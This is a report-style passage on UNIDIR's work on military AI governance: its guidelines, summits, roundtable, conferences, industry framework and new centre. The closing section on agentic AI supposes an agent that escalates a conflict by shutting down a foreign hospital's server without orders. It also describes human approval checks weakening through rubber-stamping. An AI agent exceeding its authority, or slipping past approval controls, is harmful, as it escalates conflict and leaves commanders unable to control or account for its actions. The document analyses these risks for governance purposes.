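One guideline concerns whether a government should publish its strategy. Publishing it lets citizens scrutinise military plans and reassures other states about the government's intentions, but it could also help an enemy. A defence ministry might publish its principles, the names of the responsible bodies and its procedure for legal reviews, while keeping test results and details of particular systems secret. It would then need to decide who outside the ministry can check the secret part, which the guidelines on oversight and verification address.

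UNIDIR published its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) on 19 October, after inviting comments on the draft. The 103 guidelines are a lot for a small ministry. UNIDIR tells states to revise their strategy as they learn, rather than aim for a perfect one at the first attempt.

UNIDIR has also compared the principles for responsible AI that states have adopted, and officials can look up other countries' policies on its AI Policy Portal. The peer-reviewed article *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* identifies a gap between responsible AI principles and the norms that govern military operations. Responsible use depends on the mission, so a developer or soldier may accept a principle without knowing what it requires in practice.

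UNIDIR runs training and consultations to bring more countries into the debate. Its academy runs a Women in AI Fellowship. Between November 2024 and March 2025 it held regional consultations in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page. Most participants were government experts, and the discussions were off the record. A background paper for the project found that states and scholars all agree the law applies but differ on what it requires.

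### Lessons from cyber security

AI and cyber security overlap. AI can help defenders monitor networks and attackers plan intrusions, and military AI systems are themselves targets. UNIDIR is also interested in cyber diplomacy as a model. Its *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) looks at what states could carry over from their cyberspace norms to military AI, including on accountability and confidence-building.

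Cyber diplomacy shows that states can agree on voluntary rules for a technology that is hard to inspect. Regional organisations often acted first. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for example, adopted confidence-building measures in 2013 and added more in 2016. In the 2013 measures, members agreed to share lists of national terms because different definitions could cause misunderstandings.

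However, progress on information security at the UN was slow. The subject has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1998, and six expert groups have worked on it, but states did not launch a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents until 2024. If diplomats took as long over military AI, the technology could change beyond recognition in the meantime.

### The UN process and the ten-step road map

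The General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, 79/239 of December 2024, led the Secretary-General to invite views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. In March 2025 Persi Paoli and Afina published a briefing note to help governments write their replies, with background, points to consider and a reading list drawn partly from UNIDIR's own research. The note made it easier for countries with few specialists to take part, but also gave UNIDIR some influence over what they wrote.

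In July 2025 Persi Paoli and colleagues set out a ten-step road map. The first and most ambitious step is a regular UN process on military AI. States would begin with shared principles and could later develop them into voluntary norms. They could also notify each other of certain exercises involving AI and report accidents and near misses. Accident reports would help everyone avoid the same mistakes, but they would also reveal a system's weaknesses to enemies, so states would probably withhold the most useful details.

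This recommendation conflicts with opinion at the 2024 workshop, where new international bodies were the least popular options. UNIDIR may have thought the Assembly's resolution had made states more open to the idea. A single process would also be easier for small delegations to follow than several.

Two steps are regional. Regional bodies could adapt measures to local threats, and then compare notes with other regions. The remaining seven are for national governments and armed forces:

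- write a strategy
- set up bodies to review AI projects
- make clear who is accountable
- improve data
- manage systems from design to disposal
- train people
- update military manuals and rules of engagement

Several of these steps address problems that UNIDIR had found in its research on autonomous weapons. Governments would review a system's legality during development and again before deployment. Commanders would be responsible for AI systems as they are for human subordinates. Governments would also dispose of systems safely, because armed groups could get hold of discarded ones.

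Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) also discuss the tools that governments already have, from binding treaties to informal guidelines. A defence ministry can start on the national steps without waiting for a diplomatic agreement, but other countries will not be able to tell whether it has followed them.

The Assembly later adopted resolution 80/58, and states held exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. These steps were broadly in line with what UNIDIR had recommended, though the Assembly had taken up the subject before the road map came out.

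### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

States held the REAIM summits in the Netherlands in February 2023, the Republic of Korea in September 2024 and Spain in February 2026. The first produced a call to action and the second a "blueprint for action".

UNIDIR facilitated the regional consultations before the Spanish summit, in which France, Kenya and Pakistan were partners. Governments discussed their policies and what they wanted from the summit, and UNIDIR also gathered views from companies, academics and civil society. Its report on the consultations, by Afina, covers practical matters such as how to test systems and respond to incidents. UNIDIR chose how to summarise states' views and added its own observations and recommendations.

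The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a separate initiative led by the United States. UNIDIR's road map credits both the declaration and the summits with widening the debate, but notes that neither includes every state. The road map would build on this work in a forum open to all UN members.

Critics worry that talk of "responsible AI" makes it easier to avoid binding rules. Participants at the first REAIM summit agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly but did not agree on what that meant, so they could support the idea while staying vague about regulation. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, warned after the summit that this might undermine efforts to set binding legal norms.

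UNIDIR's road map replies that its principles and voluntary norms would not prevent states from negotiating binding rules for particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. A general framework might even help, by letting specialist talks concentrate on a narrower subject. This is right in principle, but diplomats have limited time, and a government that opposes a treaty can point to its voluntary commitments as proof that it is already acting. The November 2026 agreement to develop rules on autonomous weapons shows that the wider debate did not stop the narrower one, but it is still unclear whether the wider debate made binding rules less likely.

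### Evidence of influence

The Secretary-General's 2025 report on science and technology, A/80/237, has four footnotes in its section on AI and autonomy, and all four cite papers by UNIDIR researchers. The section covers military uses of AI, data problems and national strategies. The citations show that UN officials rely on UNIDIR's research, but they are weaker evidence of influence on governments, because UNIDIR is part of the UN.

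There is less evidence that others have adopted UNIDIR's wording. The same UN report says a "whole-of-life approach" to governing military AI is critical, and cites a UNIDIR paper to explain what this involves. In other cases the language came from states. The road map takes its title from resolution 79/239, and UNIDIR began its guidelines on national strategies after the Secretary-General and the REAIM summit called for such strategies.

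Changes in what states do would matter most, but they are the hardest to trace to UNIDIR. More governments have adopted national strategies on military AI, according to the United Nations. Some may have used UNIDIR's draft guidelines, but governments also had other reasons to write a strategy, including pressure from allies and the spread of the technology. There are few independent assessments of UNIDIR's influence. A good test would be to compare strategies written before and after the guidelines, and to ask the officials who wrote them what they had used. It is too early to do this for the final version, which came out less than two months ago.

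## From 2024: Meetings with companies and armed forces, and a permanent centre

Companies make many of the decisions that UNIDIR wants governments to oversee. They design the systems, choose the training data and often maintain the software after an armed force has bought it. Since 2024 UNIDIR has tried to get developers, soldiers and diplomats to talk to each other, first in a small roundtable and then at public conferences. In 2026 it started work on guidelines for companies and opened a permanent centre on AI.

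### The roundtable

UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. UNIDIR's web page for RAISE lists 26 members. Six work for companies, two of them at Microsoft and one each at Hitachi America, Fujitsu's defence business and the smaller firms Cassi AI and Advai. The defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore and the Dutch foreign ministry each have a member. Most of the others are researchers, including some from China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the United States. Nobody on the list is from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or a large arms manufacturer, though some members have chosen not to be listed.

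At Bellagio, UNIDIR led a discussion of how armed forces and security agencies were using AI, and the participants then chose six priorities for further work. Joining RAISE does not imply any position on security issues. This makes it easier for Russians and Americans to take part together, but it also makes any agreement between them weak evidence of what their governments would accept.

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) sets out the six priorities: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, management of systems throughout their life, and the risk of destabilization.

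The first priority came from frustration with arguments over definitions, which had slowed the early talks on autonomous weapons. Participants thought universal definitions were unattainable. UNIDIR would instead compile a "living" lexicon showing how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control", along with a list of the risks that worry each region. It would then identify where states agree and disagree. A lexicon would alert diplomats to differences in usage before they drafted a text that each side read differently, but it would not settle disputes such as the one over human control. In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed a lexicon among the things it planned to produce.

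Afina and Persi Paoli distinguish between trust in states, in the technology and in people. A navy might trust a rival's promises but doubt that its drones will work as well at sea as they did in tests. It might also trust the drones but not the contractor who tested them. The brief recommends giving companies and armed forces incentives to follow agreed principles. It also recommends that states publish their interpretations of the law.

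It also calls for "red lines", including for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It says these must rest on evidence and avoid exaggerated fears. That is sensible for systems that already exist, but a red line for a future system has to rely partly on forecasts, because if states wait for direct evidence of a new danger, that evidence may come from an accident.

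### The Global Conference

UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics on 27–28 March 2025. Over 500 people attended at the Palais des Nations in Geneva, and another 6,000 took part online. UNIDIR received more than 245 abstracts. The conference took place a few weeks before the deadline for states to send the UN Secretary-General their views on military AI.

UNIDIR published the findings in three reports in June 2026, two days before the second conference. The reports were meant to give the conference a starting point, but speakers had very little time to use them. *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) covers governance and describes the approaches four countries presented.

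| Country | Approach | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Organise data first, and start with logistics | Private companies own much of the critical digital infrastructure |
| United Arab Emirates | Develop technology jointly with partners from different blocs | Simply buying technology does not create accountability |
| Singapore | Build up enough national expertise to judge AI independently | Training often covers the risks but not the opportunities |
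| China | Build trust between major powers and regulate military AI in tiers | Export controls and unequal access to AI |

The Dutch speaker estimated that data governance takes roughly 80% of the effort needed to get an AI system working. He also described the Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles largely on its own. It runs on an optimisation algorithm that the Dutch do not count as AI, so a rule that applied only to AI would not cover it.

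In unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, terminology again caused confusion for some time because a single Chinese term covered both "AI safety" and "AI security". The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. Civilian researchers used it for values such as privacy and social well-being, while defence organisations put more emphasis on reliability and keeping systems governable. A company and a defence ministry can therefore check different things before calling a system responsible.

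Speakers also discussed how to verify an agreement on AI. Software is hard to inspect, but advanced chips have serial numbers and only a few companies make them. Afina and Mannsperger describe checking hardware as the most workable approach, although they think trust has to come first. But states already track chips through export controls, which China sees as an attempt to hold back its development, and a verification system built on the same controls could damage that trust from the start.

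Several other disagreements ran through the conference:

- **Human control and the law.** Many states treat human involvement as a condition for obeying the law of armed conflict. Others argue that the law contains no specific duty of this kind, and that people are sometimes the weak point.
- **Where to negotiate.** Some speakers valued the REAIM summits as a place to try out ideas. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy warned that states left out of an agreement have every reason to reopen it later.
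- **Speed.** Jibu Elias of Mozilla wanted slower, more careful development. Arnault Valli of the defence company Comand AI expected regulation to trail behind technology, and asked which legal standards should be non-negotiable in the meantime.

The second conference, on 18–19 June 2026, followed three days of informal talks between states on military AI. According to the agenda for UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), the first day dealt with the technology and its applications, and the second with the views of different groups and next steps. The data analysis company Palantir gave a half-hour demonstration on AI governance. Speakers from the arms manufacturers Helsing and Kongsberg joined others from Microsoft and the UN human rights office on a panel about turning international norms into industry practice, and investors had a separate panel.

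Delegates heard from several companies that make military technology, and diplomats from China, Russia, France, the Republic of Korea, Brazil and Egypt spoke in the closing sessions. The agenda listed no American diplomat and nobody from the ICRC or Stop Killer Robots, the best-known campaign against autonomous weapons.

UNIDIR says the second conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide" but does not explain how it counted them. The figure describes reach rather than attendance and may include people who saw a post or a short clip online, so it is not comparable with the roughly 6,500 who took part in 2025.

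UNIDIR also runs an older conference series on new technologies, the Innovations Dialogue. UNIDIR scheduled the 2026 edition for 11 November, on electromagnetic disruption.

### Guidelines for companies

At the REAIM summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a framework for how companies should behave when working on military AI. UNIDIR's web page *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* calls the framework "proposed" and invites companies to help write it, although the launch announcement from UNIDIR (2026) reads as if the guidelines already existed. In October the institute was still developing the framework, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story.

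The framework is for the whole industry, and the October consultations included defence companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Subcontractors matter because one company may train a model that another builds into a weapon, and each can blame the other if the weapon misidentifies a target.

UNIDIR wants to cover design, data, testing, deployment and maintenance, but has not yet decided what companies should do at each stage. The human rights office's advice on data at the 2025 conference gives some idea of what to expect. The office suggested collecting no more data than necessary, assessing human rights risks, and "red-teaming", where testers look for ways a system could cause harm. It also wanted good records, so that investigators could find out what went wrong.

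Suppose a company sells image recognition software for guarding a base, and the army later wants to use it to find targets. Good guidelines would have the company ask about the new use, test the software again and tell the army where it fails. The guidelines would also need to cover updates, because a new version may fail in different situations.

UNIDIR starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted unanimously in 2011. The principles already state that companies should respect human rights, so UNIDIR's task is to explain what this responsibility means for people who build military AI, rather than to persuade companies that they have it.

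Before the launch, UNIDIR and the human rights office held a closed meeting with industry representatives about misuse, gaps in testing and whether the framework was useful. The meeting was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This encourages companies to speak frankly about failures, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell which companies, if any, asked for weaker rules.

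UNIDIR will not penalise a company that ignores the framework, because the guidelines are voluntary and contributing to them creates no binding commitment. Governments could make them binding by writing them into contracts, and UNIDIR wants the framework to clarify what responsible procurement looks like. Investors could also ask for compliance. But a government at war may prefer the supplier that delivers fastest, and the guidelines will then matter only if the army insists on them.

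### Microsoft's role

Microsoft helps to pay for UNIDIR's work on AI and also helps to run the dialogue. It launched RAISE with the institute, hosted a session with it at the 2024 REAIM summit and is contributing to the industry framework. Michael Karimian, a director of digital diplomacy at Microsoft, spoke at both conferences and was one of five people who reviewed abstracts for the first one. All five belong to RAISE, though UNIDIR says they acted in an independent capacity.

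Advai, which tests AI systems, has a similar but smaller role. It supported the first conference, where its chief executive spoke. At the second, it had half an hour to present its Model Arena and explain how this could change the way armed forces evaluate and buy AI. The talk may well have been useful, but it was also a chance to reach potential customers.

The case for including companies is still strong. Afina and Persi Paoli point out that a significant part of military AI research, and much of the investment, is in the private sector. Officials who write testing rules without talking to engineers may demand something impossible, or miss a failure that developers know about. Companies also have to carry out whatever governments agree.

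There is little sign that Microsoft's money has kept criticism out of UNIDIR's reports. Afina and Mannsperger acknowledge Microsoft's support but also report the Dutch concern that private ownership of infrastructure limits a defence ministry's control. They also write that the need for profit affects the values built into AI systems. A funder's influence would be harder to see in the choice of projects. UNIDIR's main project with industry is a set of voluntary guidelines, which suits companies, but UNIDIR could hardly produce anything else because it has no power to regulate.

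Companies can give evidence without funding the meeting or helping to choose its speakers. UNIDIR could separate these roles by pooling corporate donations and keeping donors off its juries. It could also name everyone who works on the framework, as some contributors are currently anonymous. Anonymity is reasonable for a discussion group like RAISE but harder to justify for guidelines, because readers should know whether a company helped to write the rules for its own products.

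### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the day before the second conference. In the launch interview, UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss said that many groups were working on AI governance without connecting effectively. Persi Paoli added that many of the best practices in testing and accountability were emerging outside the security field. The centre is supposed to bring these practices in.

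The centre's work has three pillars: "knowledge" (research), "dialogue" (meetings) and "action" (training and practical tools such as the guidelines on national strategies). Much of this work predates the centre, which brings together all of UNIDIR's work on AI, including RAISE, the conference and the industry framework. Its team of eight comes from the Security and Technology Programme. UNIDIR calls the centre permanent, but it depends on UNIDIR, which relies on voluntary contributions.

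UNIDIR manages the centre, and the new advisory council provides expert input. The centre's web page lists its staff but no council members, so it is hard to judge how independent or balanced the council is. The new forum, launched in October, is open to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society.

The Associated Press called the centre the first international forum for key players on military AI, although the REAIM summits began in 2023. It also reported that Geiss "was vague on exactly what the initiative will do". This is a fair concern, because RAISE and the conference already bring together the same kinds of people. UNIDIR says the centre will provide continuity between temporary policy processes and make it easier for developing countries to take part. The centre could be useful if it does that between summits, when small delegations have few other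 ways to follow the subject.

Geiss told reporters that all five major nuclear powers had funded the centre: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The story gives no amounts. When Afina and Mannsperger listed the funders of UNIDIR's work on AI and autonomy in June, France was the only one of the five included. The others may have contributed since then, or Geiss may have been counting their general support for the institute. Even small contributions would have some diplomatic value, because they would make it harder for any of the five to dismiss the centre as a rival's project.

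One of the centre's new projects is about the misuse of AI by armed groups. Geiss said these groups already use AI for logistics and to plan and carry out operations. The industry framework could help if it led companies to check their customers and watch for misuse. It would do less about models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back.

On 18 November, UNIDIR (2026) announced an event on the centre's first six months, which end on 17 December. The event covers the centre's progress, its activities and ways to get involved. So far, the centre has mainly held meetings and issued publications, including the final guidelines on national strategies and a paper on agentic AI.

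### Agentic AI

Agentic AI can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. It was one of the centre's first research priorities, and UNIDIR published its paper on agents' capabilities, risks and safeguards on 5 November 2026.

UNIDIR had described the central trade-off with AI agents when it announced an earlier event, *From intelligence to agency*. Agents could outperform people in fast, complex operations where operators have too much to take in. But they can also act before an operator has seen what is happening, which makes it harder to keep them under control and within the law. The danger is greatest when their actions escalate a conflict or when nobody can tell who was behind them.

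An AI agent defending a military network might detect an intrusion, trace it to a server in another country and shut the server down. If the server belongs to a hospital whose computers the attackers had taken over, the other government will see an attack on a hospital and will not know whether a general ordered it or the agent acted without orders. That government may retaliate before anyone finds out.

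Agents also add to the problem of systems changing after a legal review. At the June conference, Ulysse Richard of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs spoke about fixed rules for systems that remember and change their priorities. An agent may start to act differently after months of collecting information, or when the army connects it to a new tool.

The obvious safeguards are to limit the tools an agent can use, keep a record of its actions and require human approval for the dangerous ones. Approval is the hardest to get right. If a person has to check every step, the agent loses most of its speed, and someone who receives hundreds of requests a day will soon approve them without much thought. It would make more sense to let the agent disconnect its own side's computers freely but require a commander's approval before it acts on anyone else's. Even this rule would be hard to keep in a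 war, when waiting for the commander could mean losing the network.
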